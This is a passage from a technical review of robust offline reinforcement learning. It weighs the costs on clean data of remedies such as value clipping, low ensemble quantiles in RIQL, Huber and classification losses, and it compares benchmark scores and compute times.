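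Tarasov and colleagues set v_min and v_max to the smallest and largest discounted returns in each dataset. These returns are computed from the recorded rewards in order, so false next states do not change the range as long as the log keeps its episodes together. False rewards do change it. If 30% of rewards are random draws from −30 to 30, the noise in a long discounted return has a standard deviation of about 67 at γ = 0.99, and the extremes of the range would spread much further.

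A ceiling on values taken from the logged returns can be too low, since offline learning aims to do better than the policy that produced the data. This may have happened on the HalfCheetah data from a random policy. With squared error, ReBRAC, IQL and LB-SAC scored 29.5, 18.9 and 28.2, all well above the random policy. With classification, they scored 13.4, 1.9 and 10.0. A ceiling set by the random policy's returns would explain all three drops, but there are other possible reasons. The Hopper data from a random policy show no such pattern, and IQL's score there rose from 6.0 to 14.2 with classification.

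A value bound computed from the reward limits and γ won't exclude correct values if the limits are right, but it may be very loose because no policy earns the maximum reward at every step. A looser bound is safer than a tighter one on data that may be clean, and it still keeps value estimates from falling indefinitely.

### The price of a low ensemble quantile

On clean data, the estimates from RIQL's networks differ mostly where coverage is thin, so taking a low quantile penalizes rare actions most. Suppose a common action is worth 70 and a rare one 75, and the networks' estimates have standard deviations of 1 and 10 respectively. With five networks and α = 0.1, the average penalty is 0.90 standard deviations, so the estimates are 69.1 and 66.0, and the worse action ranks higher. With α = 0.25, they are 69.5 and 70.0, and the better action ranks slightly higher.

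Repeated backups can increase a penalty from 0.90σ to 90σ. Any difference in the penalty between rare and common actions remains in the advantage.

Some pessimism about rare actions is useful, since a high value estimate for a rarely tried action is often wrong. LB-SAC, which is much more pessimistic, matched IQL's average on the clean locomotion data (74.9 against 74.1). But it scored 0.0 on both medium mazes, where IQL scored about 74. The two methods also learn their policies differently, so we can't attribute the failure to pessimism alone.

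RIQL takes slightly more computing time than IQL. On Hopper, Yang and colleagues measured 9.2 seconds per 1,000 training steps for RIQL and 8.7 for IQL, a difference of about 6%. Over three million steps, that comes to 7.7 hours for RIQL and 7.3 for IQL. Behavioural cloning took 3.8 seconds per 1,000 steps, EDAC 14.1 and the Decision Transformer 28.9.

Searching for settings takes far more compute time. Trying 24 combinations with four seeds each takes about 736 hours for one task and one kind of corruption, or a month if the runs are done one after another.

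### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Errors it handles | Cost on clean data | Strength of evidence on the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber loss on single records | outlying targets, if most similar records are sound | undervalues rare good outcomes where next states are random; may slow learning | the bias follows from arithmetic; tests against squared error disagree |
| Huber loss on the average error | states with large average errors, but not false next states | no bias in a table; needs a second learned function | proof, and online tests in small environments by Patterson and colleagues |
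| Normalised states | errors that are larger in some coordinates than in others | probably none | moderate; earlier clean tests found little effect |
| Low ensemble quantile | doubtful states and actions | undervalues rare actions; about 6% more computing time | time measured on one task; pessimism mostly calculated |
| Median of the ensemble | one or two stray networks | no average penalty; similar computing time | calculated, not isolated in a clean test |
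| Target clipping | impossible values | none with correct bounds; flattens the best values if the upper bound is too low | arithmetic, with indirect support from classification |
| Classification loss | impossible values and very large gradients | large for IQL (74.1 to 61.6), negligible for ReBRAC | strong for these methods: 18 locomotion datasets, ten seeds |
| RIQL as a whole | all four kinds of corruption, to different degrees | none against the original IQL baseline; perhaps 2 points against a stronger one | weak: clean averages inferred from percentages, and baselines from different studies |
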